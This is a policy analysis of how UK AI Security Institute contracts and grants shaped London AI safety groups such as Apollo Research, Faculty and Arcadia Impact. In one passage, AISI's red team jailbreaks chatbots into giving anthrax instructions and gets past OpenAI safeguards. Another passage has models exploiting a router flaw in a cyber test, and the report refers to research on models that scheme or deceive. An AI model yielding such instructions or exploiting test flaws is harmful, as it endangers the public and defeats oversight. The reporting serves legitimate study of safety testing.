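| May 2024 | Building deception tests for AISI and working for OpenAI | Three papers out; wants tests that look inside models | Advice to Britain, the United States, Singapore and the United Nations |
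| December 2024 | Pre-release tests for companies; next, tests of sabotage | Developing a new method; wants a bigger team | Mostly European Union rules |
| May 2026 | Second priority, behind research into how scheming arises | No team listed | Loss of control, companies' internal use of AI, automated AI research |

Apollo planned to do testing and policy work before the government had paid it anything. The main change was in interpretability, in the first half of 2025.

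### What happened to the interpretability team

In its first year, Apollo Research's team kept its work private for six months because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable models, and so it missed out on outside criticism. It also tried to develop a new theory and a new technique together in about nine months, and the technique gave mostly negative results. Apollo Research admitted that it had moved to large models before it understood how the method behaved on small ones.

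In December 2024, Apollo Research still wanted the team to grow. It thought the field needed a research centre outside the AI companies, hoped to become that centre, and was looking for a large funder. A big philanthropic donor had commissioned it to propose a programme for the whole field.

Within six months the team's leader, Lee Sharkey, had left Apollo, which he co-founded, for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. He had recently moved when Filan (2025) interviewed him that June for *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Sharkey explained on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* that he and his colleagues had decided it was better for Apollo to "double down on the evals side of things". He said this left his team "a bit in the lurch", but that everyone agreed with the decision. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq moved to Goodfire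 with him.

Sharkey didn't explain why evaluations deserved priority at the time, or mention any government. He was still involved with Apollo and had introduced Goodfire's founders to each other, so he had reasons to describe the split in a way that was kind to both sides.

Money probably contributed to the team's departure from Apollo. The team was trying to divide a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, into small parts that each do a recognisable job, and the first version of its method needed a lot of computer memory. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that Goodfire had raised $50 million while Apollo depended on philanthropy. Sharkey agreed that private money could make a big difference to how far the work could scale. If no large funder responded to Apollo's appeal of December 2024, that alone could explain why the team left.

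If the British government was responsible, the effect was slow, because the team was still hoping to expand more than a year after the partnership began. Officials had also shown interest in interpretability. In October 2023 DSIT introduced Apollo as a group that studies models' behaviour and interprets "their inner workings", and gave large interpretability experiments as an example of research that needed public computing power.

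AISI hired Apollo to build evaluations, and none of the 25 awards published since 2023 lists interpretability as its purpose. An organisation with paying customers for half of its work and only donors for the other half will feel a pull towards the paid half, even if no customer asks it to drop anything, and AISI contributed to that pull.

### Other reasons for Apollo to choose testing

AI companies were a bigger part of the demand. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its contributions to 16 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI published 12 of them, Anthropic three and Meta one. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of one of the Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6. The first card came out in August 2024, and six were out by Sharkey's interview in June 2025. The companies' demand therefore grew in the months when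 Apollo chose evaluations over interpretability. By then the AISI contract was already at least a year old.

In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, an American type of company that commits itself to a social purpose as well as to profit. It said that demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It named AI companies and users of AI agents as customers, but not governments. That November it announced a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators would work for four months across training, testing and internal use, according to the list of recent posts beside Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024).

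Donors paid for most of Apollo's early work. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023, four months before the Taskforce partnership, with a focus on interpretability and detecting deception. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700 and lists evaluations of models' capabilities ahead of interpretability. Together the grants total $3.7 million, roughly twelve times the value of the £232,518 test-task contract that Apollo may have held. By May 2024 Apollo had received money from seven philanthropic sources and won two commercial contracts.

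There is little sign that donors wanted Apollo to give up interpretability. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who backed Apollo on Manifund in 2023, was excited about deception evaluations and interpretability, and most of all about combining them. Apollo wanted this too, and in an early job advertisement it called interpretability tools for evaluations its ultimate goal, because checking a model's internals as well as its behaviour would give better assurance than checking behaviour alone. So Apollo dropped interpretability as a way to test for deception, but still aimed to test for it.

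European rules explain more of the policy work than British demand does. In the second half of 2024 Apollo's governance team concentrated on the EU's AI Act. It took part in drafting the Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, and joined work on European technical standards. Apollo planned to move some of this effort to Britain and the United States in 2025.

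The American part of that plan grew fastest. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo was opening an office in Washington because American officials had become much more interested in its work, and it had already opened one in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate that September. Apollo's policy work does respond to government interest, but the interest it cited was American. The update doesn't mention AISI, although it says that Charlotte Stix, Apollo's head of governance, led a chapter of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, for which AISI provides the secretariat.

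According to the same update, Apollo now puts evaluations second to what it calls the "Science of Scheming", which complicates the idea that it keeps moving towards testing. Its reason is that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo is studying whether longer and more demanding training makes models more likely to deceive people. It also has a team that builds and sells Watcher, software that monitors AI coding agents and blocks harmful actions.

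One change at Apollo does trace back to AISI. In May 2024 Apollo had its own software for building and running evaluations and planned to keep extending it. Six months later it adopted Inspect, AISI's free toolkit, and promised to contribute features to it. AISI gained this influence by giving the software away, without having to pay for it. The switch affected how Apollo runs its tests, but probably not which risks it tests for.

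### Advai, Arcadia Impact and Conjecture

Advai, which started in 2020, was testing AI systems well before its contract with the Taskforce. Its chief executive, David Sully, said in October 2023 that safety and security had been its main focus for three years, according to *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce* (Carruthers, 2023). An eight-week contract could hardly have turned it into a testing company. Its work for the Taskforce was on the weaknesses of large language models, whereas its products also cover other kinds of AI, such as computer vision. The contract may have drawn it further into language models, but most AI companies were moving towards them in 2023.

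A different part of the government had a much greater effect on Advai. Carruthers said the company had "grown out of UK Ministry of Defence contracts" and was one of the most successful to come through the Defence and Security Accelerator, which funds new ideas for the armed forces and security agencies. Government demand therefore probably helped make Advai a testing company, three years before the Taskforce existed.

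The evidence is better for Arcadia Impact, but it covers only one of Arcadia's activities, maintaining Inspect Evals. AISI pays for most of this work and its budget largely set the size of the team, so the collection would not exist in this form without AISI's money. But Arcadia was a willing partner. It also spent its own and donors' money on the work, which it would have had little reason to do if it were only following its customer.

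Arcadia's other programmes, including LASR Labs, train researchers. AISI's payments for Inspect Evals aren't evidence that it influenced what those researchers study. The money could have had an indirect effect if Arcadia's managers spent time on AISI's requests that they would otherwise have spent on training, but Arcadia hasn't published figures that would show whether they did.

Conjecture, a London company that began AI safety research in 2022, is a more useful comparison. It wasn't among the Taskforce's 11 partners and the table of awards lists no contract with it, so its dealings with the government have no obvious starting date. It did a good deal of interpretability research early on, and Braun, who later helped to found Apollo, worked mostly on interpretability there. In February 2023, the company adopted a new main research direction, designing AI systems whose reasoning people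 can follow. Conjecture, too, had therefore moved interpretability out of the centre of its plans, two months before the government announced the Taskforce. One company's decision doesn't prove much, but young research groups often change direction, and for many reasons.

### The change of remit in February 2025

The renaming of AISI ought to be a good test of which organisations follow the government's lead, because ministers publicly dropped a subject. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's priorities, and excludes bias and freedom of speech. However, Kyle claimed that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start.

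Meyer (2025) disputed this in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. He pointed out that Rishi Sunak had also asked the institute to study social harms, including AI's potential to manipulate public opinion and to reinforce biases in transport or emergency services. The institute had also invited grant applications on these subjects. The government's purchases and grants before and after the change suggest that both sides were partly right.

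| | Before 14 February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 20 awards, mainly for work on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and safeguards | Five awards: cyber and autonomy tests, recruiting study participants, critical infrastructure, a review of risk methods, the International AI Safety Report |
| Grants | Systemic AI Safety Grants, on AI's effects on the systems society relies on | Challenge Fund (safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience) and the Alignment Project |

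The contracts support Kyle's account. None of the 20 earlier awards was described as being for work on bias, discrimination or free speech, so AISI had no such outside work to stop buying. Some of the descriptions are vague, however, and the fund that Smarter Society ran may have paid for tests on almost any subject. The contracts also still included research on society, since Prolific's covered studies of AI's effects on people.

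AISI's grants changed more. The Systemic AI Safety Grants, which opened before AISI was renamed, funded projects on subjects such as disinformation and workplaces. The two programmes it launched later put much more weight on technical research, although the Challenge Fund still covered "societal resilience".

Meyer also thought that the institute no longer seemed focused on the danger of AI escaping human control. But five months later AISI launched the Alignment Project, which is largely about this danger, and in November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister about the same danger. An organisation that had taken the new name literally and dropped its research on loss of control would have missed the largest grant programme in the field.

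Few London groups had any reason to follow the change. Apollo was already working on loss of control, which the government kept as a subject. Advai's defence background suited an institute with "security" in its name, but the table of awards shows no new contract for Advai. The Ada Lovelace Institute was the most affected, as it works on the subjects that ministers had dropped. Michael Birtwistle, one of its associate directors, complained to Meyer that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority, and that it was unclear who would deal with the harms it had promised to tackle. The Ada Lovelace Institute was able to keep working on these subjects because it had core funding from the Nuffield Foundation.

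The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is the most likely case of a group changing its work to get government funding, because AISI's Challenge Fund paid for its count of scheming incidents in 2026. But applicants to the fund propose their own projects, and the Centre already worked on extreme risks from AI. The grant may have determined which study it did that year without changing its wider priorities.

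The change of remit is a limited test of the government's influence, because the government had bought little work from London's testing groups on the subjects it dropped. Their lack of reaction doesn't show that they would resist a change affecting their own work. If AISI gave up research on deception, Apollo's response would be much more informative.

### The comparison with METR and Redwood Research

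METR and Redwood Research, both in California, do work related to Apollo's, but neither is a clean comparison. Both were Taskforce partners in 2023, METR under its old name, ARC Evals. Neither appears as a supplier in the award notices, but Apollo doesn't either, so both may have done paid work for Britain.

METR's history still counts against the claim that safety groups turn to testing because of British money. It tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model came out in March 2023, a month before the British government announced its taskforce. Demand from an AI company and the concerns of METR's founders were enough to make it a testing organisation, and both factors were present in Apollo's case.

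Like Conjecture and Apollo, Redwood did interpretability research in its early years, but from late 2023 it became best known for research on control and didn't become mainly a testing contractor. If Apollo had stayed as close to research as Redwood while the British government paid for its tests, that would have been fairly good evidence against the government's influence. Apollo ended up between a research group like Redwood and a testing contractor, with a large testing business and a research programme that now takes priority over it.

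Three organisations are too few to settle the question, and they differ in more than who their customers are. Location may matter as much as British contracts, since METR and Redwood are close to the AI companies' headquarters, while Apollo has had to open an office in San Francisco to be near them. The American government was also interested in this work, and Apollo joined the consortium run by AISI's American counterpart.

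Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq, from Apollo's former interpretability team, continued the same research at Goodfire, which had private investors. This suggests that funding was one reason interpretability left Apollo. But the missing funds were donations or investment, and AISI hadn't been paying for the work.

### Did the safety groups shape the government instead?

The opposite account is that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI persuaded the government to share their worries in 2023, and it then bought the work they were already offering. Critics of the Bletchley summit complained that it gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

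The Taskforce's own emphasis moved from using AI models to testing them within six months, which is good evidence for this account. Carruthers described its original job as securing "sovereign capabilities" and the wide adoption of safe and reliable AI models, as part of a plan to make Britain a science and technology superpower by 2030. By the end of October 2023, DSIT was describing the Taskforce's mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks at the frontier of AI.

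During those six months the Taskforce brought in people from the safety field, including Christiano and Bengio as members of its advisory board and Jade Leung, whom it hired from OpenAI. In the October report Hogarth thanked an "emerging international network of people who take this technology seriously". He wrote that researchers had been telling their contacts to join the Taskforce and that others had used up goodwill with company leaders to promote it. This is unusually direct evidence that people outside the government helped build the body that would later buy their field's work.

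Some of the government's language also came from the groups. The October report described Apollo as evaluating "high-risk failure modes, such as deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its makers' aims but doesn't. Apollo had used almost the same words in its job advertisement. Officials often borrow a partner's description of itself, so the match shows only that they accepted Apollo's account of the problem. That autumn, Apollo also published recommendations for the summit and the new institute, and ministers saw its demonstration at Bletchley.

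There are good reasons to doubt that the government simply adopted the safety groups' agenda. It announced the Taskforce a month before Apollo existed, and Apollo had only about seven staff when the partnership began, so Apollo can't have been the main influence. AI companies promised early access to their models that June, which gave the government a practical reason to set up a testing team. The national security officials on the advisory board would have cared about cyberattacks and biological weapons without encouragement from safety nonprofits. The Taskforce also hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms, and made those harms one of the four themes of its demonstrations, which it probably would not have done if it had only been following the safety groups.

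The evidence that the safety field influenced the government in 2023 is stronger than the evidence that the government changed the London groups' aims that year. The influence seems to have come mostly through individuals such as Christiano and Leung, and much less through London organisations, which were small or new. American donors helped too. Open Philanthropy was paying for Apollo's work on deception before the Taskforce sought Apollo's help.

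Both kinds of influence could also operate at once. A donor might pay a group to study a danger, the group might help convince officials that the danger is serious, and the officials might then buy tests for it from the same group. In that case the government's money would strengthen an agenda the group already had, and comparing its aims before and after the first contract would show little change.

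### How strong is the evidence for each group?

| Organisation | Evidence that the government changed its agenda | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Weak for its aims; some for its choice of testing over interpretability, though AI companies probably mattered more | Its income from each customer in 2024 and 2025 |
| Advai | Almost none for AISI; fairly good for the Ministry of Defence before 2023 | Its customers and products in each year since 2020 |
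| Arcadia Impact | Strong for Inspect Evals; unknown for its training programmes | Staff time on each programme before and after January 2025 |
| Conjecture | None | Any record of paid work for the government |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Moderate for one study; weak for its wider priorities | Its grant application, and any changes AISI asked for |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Some evidence against, since it kept working on subjects that ministers had dropped | Projects it turned down or left unfinished for lack of public money |

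## How could the government's custom shrink or end?

AISI's growing budget doesn't protect any particular supplier. In the table of awards, the last contract to go to a London organisation was Deloitte's in February 2025, and the next five went elsewhere. London's share of the custom has probably shrunk, but it hasn't disappeared. Arcadia Impact was still working for AISI in autumn 2025 without appearing in the notices, and one contract from that year has no confirmed supplier.

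A supplier could lose AISI's custom because the institute has less money, does the work itself or can't get the models it wants to test. The supplier could also stop working for AISI because another company buys it or it finds better customers.

### AISI's budget since 2023

| Date | Announcement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Launch of the Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million to start |
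| June 2025 | Spending Review, which sets ministries' budgets for several years | £240 million |
| October 2025 | DSIT's research plans | £66 million for 2025–26, then £60 million a year to March 2030 |
| 24 October 2026 | Treasury announcement before the Budget | £120 million more |
| 28 October 2026 | Budget | The same £120 million |

AISI's £240 million was a small cut once spread over four years, though it sounded like an increase when Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of a £2 billion plan for AI. DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI 9 per cent less in 2026–27 than the year before, then the same amount each year, and said in a footnote that the money was to "maintain current operations". If inflation ran at 2 per cent, AISI's budget would be worth about 16 per cent less by 2029–30 than in 2025–26.

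A cut like that could hit suppliers hard, because AISI can let short contracts lapse more easily than it can dismiss staff. The five awards from June 2025 onwards were worth at most £11.1 million. If AISI had taken the whole £6 million reduction out of contracts like these, their total value would have fallen by more than half.

The extra £120 million should prevent this for a while. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the figure, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, repeated it in his Budget speech. Neither gives the number of years the money covers. If AISI gets it evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year, about 50% more than in 2025–26. If AISI has to spend it all in one year, suppliers could see a short boom before the budget returns to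 £60 million.

Older totals are also hard to interpret. In May 2026 The Indian Express reported £360 million in government funding for AISI, again without giving the period it covered. If the total ran to March 2030, subtracting the planned £306 million would leave £54 million for the time before April 2025, about half of the £100 million announced in 2023. The Taskforce may have spent more slowly than planned, or some of its money may have gone to other bodies.

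DSIT called the figures in its published plans a guide and said it could move money away from programmes that underspent or disappointed. An institute that placed its contracts late could therefore lose some of its budget to another programme. The Cabinet Office, which took over AISI in July 2026, may follow different rules.

Still, a sudden collapse in funding looks unlikely. Governments under three prime ministers from two parties have funded AISI, and the latest increase came as ministers grew more worried about AI. Before the Budget, the industry association techUK had also asked for more AISI funding, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

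The Budget also created other possible customers. A procurement scheme run by the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, will buy research on AI security and assurance as well as health care. HM Treasury announced £60 million more for the scheme, while techUK's list after the Budget gives £80 million. A new National Agentic Security Unit will receive £40 million to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Selling to these bodies would reduce a London group's dependence on AISI but not on the government.

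### Contracts that end on 31 March

Parliament approves ministries' spending a year at a time, and a ministry can carry only some unspent money into the next year. Officials therefore have a strong reason to buy work that suppliers can finish by 31 March, when the financial year ends. New purchases have to wait for the next year's budget and then for a new competition.

The table of awards shows how this can affect suppliers. In 2024, contracts with Rethink Priorities, FutureHouse, Gryphon, Faculty and Pattern Labs all ended between 31 March and 25 April. The next contract with a known date was Deloitte's, on 2 July. Part of that gap fell during a general election campaign, when officials usually avoid new commitments, but there was a similar gap in 2025 without an election. Three suppliers' contracts ended on 31 March that year, and DSIT's next award to a builder of tests was on 1 July.

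The wait can be longer. If AISI opens and closes bidding in April, then takes 103 days from 30 April to start the work, as it did for the capture-the-flag evaluations, the winner would begin on 11 August, more than four months after its last contract ended. A nonprofit with five specialists who each cost £8,000 a month would spend about £175,000 to keep them on during that gap, or three-quarters of the value of the test-task contract that Apollo may have carried out.

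A supplier can cover the gap between contracts with reserves or income from other customers, or by charging more while a contract lasts. Otherwise it has to lay off staff, and may not have the right people when AISI next needs them.

Some later contracts avoided the problem. RAND Europe's ran from January to July 2026, across the end of the financial year, and the capture-the-flag work eventually continued until September 2025. DSIT said in its research plans that it would move some money between years when projects were unavoidably delayed. But small suppliers may not have noticed much improvement. AISI's funding for Arcadia's work on Inspect Evals in autumn 2025 covered only three months.

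### Work that AISI now does itself

Now that AISI has more than 100 technical staff, it does more of one kind of work itself than the Taskforce did in 2023, but it still buys other kinds.

| Bought in 2023–24 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and tests of safeguards, from Faculty, Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs | AISI has its own red team. The last such purchase in the table of awards began in November 2024, though grants can still pay for the work. |
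| Cyber evaluations, from Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs | AISI still buys them, mainly through the Rethink Priorities UK contract worth up to £5 million. |
| Biology and chemistry tests, from Gryphon, FutureHouse and Deloitte | The last purchase in the table is Deloitte's of February 2025. AISI now pays Prolific to find people for uplift studies. |
| Test tasks, from Rethink Priorities and possibly Apollo | AISI's staff study whether models recognise tests, and a grant pays the ELLIS Institute for similar research. |

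Testing safeguards is the clearest case of AISI replacing suppliers. The Indian Express described AISI's red team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This work sounds much like the "jailbreaking pipeline" in Faculty's January 2024 contract. AISI may also still be using suppliers' tools, since it owned everything Faculty developed under the December 2024 order and would not have to pay for it again.

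In AISI's latest cyber test, Zero Energy, a model has to break into the simulated network of an invented company. AISI built the test with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). SpecterOps isn't in the table of awards, so it may have worked as a subcontractor, without pay, or under an unpublished contract.

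Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the cybersecurity test Zero Energy in every run they completed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the test had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Tests like this cost far more to build than to run and may not stay difficult for long, so AISI will have to keep commissioning or building harder ones.

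Building them well is also difficult. A mistake in the network's router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking in from outside. AISI itself reported the mistake, along with other limits: the models' safeguards were off and no human defenders were working against them. AISI's own experts, an outside specialist and a government reviewer all missed the router mistake, which is a good reason to keep paying for specialist help.

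AISI's pay limit gives it another reason to use outside suppliers. The £5 million maximum for Rethink Priorities UK would pay 34 people for a year at the £145,000 ceiling, before other employment costs. AISI was prepared to spend up to that much on an outside supplier even after building its own team. So far it has hired many staff and kept using outside suppliers, but those suppliers are less often in London.

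### The dispute over American models

AISI's voluntary agreements with AI companies, most of them American, looked like a strength in April 2026. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, that AISI couldn't test. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told a parliamentary committee in writing that Anthropic had offered the model only to a set of American organisations. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

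On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the US government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and OpenAI declined to comment.

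The American official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model, but Bloomberg called it a change. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't show which is right, because American agencies could have tested that model first.

The dispute ended quickly. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

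Narayan was confident that the access would continue but wouldn't promise it. He said that because Britain relied on another country's technology, it had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (reported by The Indian Express). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI was without Mythos 5.1 for longer, because Anthropic had withheld it before Politico published its story.

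OpenAI, at least, has continued to cooperate. The Zero Energy results show that AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November.

### What lost access would do to an outside evaluator

A supplier building a test for AISI may not need the newest model, because it can check that the tasks work and adjust their difficulty with publicly available models. AISI needs early access later, to run the finished test on an unreleased model. A short interruption to that access would therefore delay AISI's results more than a supplier's work. The shortest dated contract in the table of awards lasted four weeks, so one 17-day dispute is unlikely to have ended any contract.

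A long interruption would be worse. AISI would have less reason to order tests of dangerous abilities if it could test a model only after its public release, and no reason to order tests for a model it could never use. Rethink Priorities UK's cyber and autonomy work would probably suffer most. Prolific's human studies could continue with public models, and RAND Europe's infrastructure study did not need an unreleased model.

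London evaluators could also lose access to models directly. Earlier in 2026 the American government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order could shut out a London group's British staff even if the group was working for Anthropic rather than AISI. Opening an American office would help only if the group hired Americans there.

Early access before release may also become less useful. According to Inc. Russia's (2026) summary of a letter that AISI's directors sent to the prime minister in November, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and some models may never reach the market. An evaluator that waits for the release candidate would miss this period. The directors also planned to publish draft voluntary standards for monitoring models and managing risks. If companies adopted these, evaluators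 might find more private customers, but the standards wouldn't oblige anyone to hire them.

### Faculty's sale and Apollo's American turn

A supplier can also outgrow AISI. Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy Faculty, ten months after the end of Faculty's last AISI contract with a published end date. The sale therefore can't explain why AISI stopped placing published orders with the firm. If Accenture bought the whole company, Faculty's existing contracts could also have continued, because the legal supplier would be the same.

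Accenture's purchase of Faculty made AISI's custom less important to the business. Faculty already had much larger contracts with other ministries, and Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so losing a safeguards contract worth £300,000 would hardly matter to it. But Accenture could now decide that safety testing is too small a business to keep specialists for, and AISI would then lose a supplier it had used since 2023.

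Apollo became an American public benefit corporation in the same month, which lets it raise money from investors, and it was expanding in San Francisco and Washington. AISI had been one of its first two commercial customers, but by 2026 OpenAI was a far more visible customer. Apollo's access to OpenAI's models came from its own agreements.

The change probably closed one source of British money to Apollo, since companies could not apply to the Challenge Fund. Apollo could still bid for contracts, and many American suppliers have won them.

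American government money may not replace the British government's custom. AISI's closest American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly an eighth of AISI's £60 million. Apollo's new offices make more sense as a way to reach companies, and perhaps other American agencies with bigger budgets.

These changes could matter if ministers decide to buy from British firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for testing critical infrastructure, which domestic firms would meet, and they name Faculty and Apollo as part of Britain's existing industry. Whether either would still count as domestic depends on how the government defines the term. techUK wants it to judge companies by what they build, whom they employ and how much they invest in Britain, and Apollo's London staff would help it under that test.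 A rule based on ownership or place of incorporation could exclude both firms, while Rethink Priorities might qualify through its British arm.

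## Can an organisation paid by the government stay independent of it?

Independence can mean at least four things for a group the government pays, and a group can have one without the others.

| Freedom | What it means in practice | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| To choose topics | The group decides which dangers to study | A customer that pays for some subjects and ignores the rest |
| To publish | The group can release its results, including embarrassing ones | Secrecy terms, or a customer that owns the results |
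| To criticise the customer | The group can tell the public that the government is wrong | Fear of losing the next contract |
| From conflicting clients | None of the group's other clients gains or loses from its findings | Selling services to the companies it tests |

Faculty could easily survive without AISI, so it has little to lose by criticising the institute. But it has many other clients whose interests may clash with AISI's. By contrast, AISI pays for most of Arcadia Impact's work on Inspect Evals, and no other client has an obvious reason to interfere with that work.

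### How much of their income comes from AISI?

A supplier that gets most of its money from one customer will find it hard to refuse that customer anything. The usual measure of this dependence is customer concentration, the share of income from the largest customer. None of the London groups publishes enough to calculate this properly, but Faculty's figures allow a decent estimate of the share of its income that comes from AISI.

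Endole, a website that collects company accounts, gives Faculty's turnover for the year to March 2025 as £41.73 million, up £9.38 million on the year before.

| | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Awards for AISI or the Taskforce | £487,325 + £1,054,475 = £1,541,800 | £298,630 |
| Faculty's turnover | £41.73m − £9.38m = £32.35m | £41.73m |
| Share | 4.8% | 0.7% |

The January 2024 contract ran 11 days into the next financial year, so the first share is slightly too high and the second slightly too low. The second share also leaves out the December 2024 order, whose price was redacted. If that order cost as much as the January 2024 contract, AISI's share in the second year was about 3.2 per cent.

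AISI was therefore a minor customer, but the government as a whole was a major one. Consolidate's *Faculty Science Limited* counts £15.6 million of public awards to the firm in 2024, more than a third of a year's turnover. That overstates the government's share of the year's income if the contracts ran for several years. Consolidate's total for all years, £1.6 billion, is no use here because it includes the maximum values of large purchasing agreements that Faculty shares with other suppliers. Ministries buy separately, so Faculty wouldn't automatically lose a contract with the education ministry by annoying AISI, though it may not want to take the risk.

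For Apollo, there is only a rough upper limit on AISI's share of first-year income, and it assumes that Apollo carried out the £232,518 test-task contract. The contract was worth roughly $295,000 at the time, or 16 per cent of the combined total of that sum and the $1,535,480 that Open Philanthropy gave Apollo in June 2023. The true share was probably lower, because Apollo also had six other donors and a second commercial contract. Apollo has since grown a lot. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed its budget at $15 million a year, according to Scene Wiki's *Apollo Research*, and a contract of the same size would be about 2 per cent of that.

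The Centre for Long-Term Resilience depends far more on one donor than on the government. Open Philanthropy gave it £4 million over three years and promised to match up to £3 million raised elsewhere. If the Centre raised exactly £3 million, the donor would supply £7 million of £10 million, or 70 per cent. A Challenge Fund grant of £50,000 to £200,000, spent in one year alongside a third of the £4 million, would be 4 to 13 per cent of the combined sum. Matching money and other donations would lower that share.

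There seem to be no public income figures for Advai or for Arcadia as a whole. The £122,870 Advai received from the Taskforce could have been a large or small part of its 2023 income, and its defence customers probably mattered more. AISI paid 59 per cent of Arcadia's budget for Inspect Evals in autumn 2025, but Arcadia also runs donor-funded training programmes.

### What the contract terms would prevent

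DSIT's order forms show some of the limits on suppliers. The order for Faculty's survey of safeguards, Contracts Finder's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), is dated 21 October 2024 and names AISI as the buyer. The December 2024 order is more relevant to independence.

One limit in that order is that AISI owns what Faculty develops. If Faculty built a tool for jailbreaking chatbots and wanted to test a bank's chatbot with it, it would have to tell AISI first, and AISI could refuse if it had a reasonable justification. This protects the public if the tool is dangerous, but AISI could also use this power to stop a supplier from showing that a tool AISI relied on didn't work well.

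The December order also includes the Crown Commercial Service's standard terms. Such terms usually require each side to keep the other's confidential information secret. If AISI showed a supplier that an unreleased model would explain how to make a nerve agent, and the developer released the model without fixing it, the supplier would normally need AISI's consent to warn the public. Such terms also usually stop a supplier from publicising a contract without approval. A supplier that thought AISI had bought the wrong test couldn't say so in a press release about the contract without that approval, though it could still criticise the government's AI policy in general.

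Suppliers can't avoid these limits by adding their own conditions, because DSIT excluded all other supplier terms from the December order. An evaluator that wanted a right to publish would have to persuade officials to write it into the special terms, as they did with Faculty's licence. A small nonprofit that needs the work may not want to start by arguing about this.

The specification of a government contract limits what the contractor can study under it. Before it started testing, Pattern Labs, the American firm that built attacks and defences for AISI, had to spend its first month agreeing the scope with AISI's safeguards researchers and writing a plan. PublicTechnology reported that the contract left out attacks meant to interrupt a service or steal users' data. If Pattern Labs' researchers had found a new way to steal data, they would have had to study it outside the contract. This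 is a reasonable way to spend public money, and the firm was free to find another customer for that work.

A grant such as the Alignment Project's leaves more of this to the recipient, though AISI can still limit publication.

AISI's publishing practices matter as much as the wording of its contracts. According to The Star, the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. A supplier's report may therefore stay private simply because AISI owns it and has not published it.

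### Faculty and the military drones

On 7 January 2025, the Guardian broke the best-known story about a conflict of interest at an AISI supplier. *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025) quoted one of Faculty's defence partners as saying that Faculty had experience of developing AI models and putting them on drones.

Faculty's partner was Hadean, a British start-up, according to Rainbow Radio's reprint of the full article, *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025). Hadean said in a press release that the two firms were working on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring how drones could operate in autonomous swarms. The Guardian understood that this work did not include weapons targeting. Faculty wouldn't tell the newspaper whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force, citing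 confidentiality agreements.

Faculty's ties to the government were much older than AISI. It had analysed data for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit. Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's adviser, gave the firm government work during the pandemic and brought its chief executive, Marc Warner, into meetings of the government's scientific advisory panel. By the time of the article, Faculty had won at least £26.6 million in public contracts, according to government disclosures. In the most recent year reported, it had sales of £32 million and lost £4.4 million.

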